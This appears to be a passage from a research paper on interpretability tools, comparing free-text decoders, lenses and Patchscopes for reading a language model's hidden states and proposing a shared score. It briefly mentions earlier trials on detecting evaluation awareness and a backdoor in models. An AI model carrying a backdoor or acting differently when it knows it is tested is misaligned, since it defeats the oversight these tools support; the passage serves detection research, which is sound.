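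Free-text decoders can express what a word list leaves out, such as who is blackmailing whom, but a plausible answer may depend little on the state being decoded. An answer didn't come from that state if it stays the same when auditors ask the same question about a state from an unrelated text, or when they compare the decoder with the plain model, as Donnelly and colleagues did.

None of the trials above measures the main advantage of these decoders. The evaluation-awareness trial involved a choice between two words, and the backdoor trial turned the Patchscope's output into ranks. Szablewski and colleagues asked for a description of the habit, but they scored the lenses differently. These trials also leave out natural-language autoencoders, activation patching and attribution graphs. It would be hard to define a score that lenses share with patching and graphs, because a lens shows which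 words a state favours, while patching and graphs show how a state or feature affects the answer. A shared score would be easier to define for the decoders. Each tool would receive the same hidden states, an interpreter who doesn't know the answer would use the tool's output to state a relation between two people or things, and the score would count false details as well as correct ones.
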